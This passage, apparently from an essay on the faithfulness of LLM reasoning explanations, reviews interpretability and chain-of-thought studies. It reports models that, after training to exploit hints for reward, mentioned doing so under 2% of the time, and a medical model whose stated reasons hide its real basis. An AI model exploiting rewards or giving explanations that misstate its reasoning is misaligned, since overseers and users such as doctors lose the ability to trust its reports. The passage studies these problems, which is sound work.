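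In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) also trace the appearance of reasoning to human texts, and add that the design of chat interfaces strengthens it. They argue further that the models only reproduce learned associations and infer nothing, which seems too strong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that it internally went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento. The model can evidently take a real intermediate step, but a written explanation describing such a step is not evidence that the model took it.

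The evidence for the first step of Agarwal and colleagues' argument is fairly good. Lindsey and colleagues explain Claude's mistaken account of its addition in the same way. They say Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums through a separate process. This could have happened without human ratings.

The evidence about human approval is much less direct. Young found that a model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did, but the 12 models differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of ratings. Anthropic's 2025 study changed the training, but rewarded models for their results rather than for human approval. According to Young's summary, this made the reasoning modestly more faithful at first, then the improvement levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for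 reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Training can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal without a matching change in its explanations, but this doesn't show that human approval widens the gap. To test that, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after training on human ratings, and see whether people found its explanations more convincing even though it acknowledged hints no more often.

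How closely an explanation needs to match the model's actual computation depends on why someone wants it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a student who asks for the value of 5! is better served by 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which shows how to calculate a factorial, than by an account of the model's internals. They contrast this with a doctor using a model that predicts epilepsy. The model's explanation lists blood counts and hormone levels, which sound medically relevant, but its prediction depends on the day of the week of the appointment. The doctor may then treat a patient based on that prediction.
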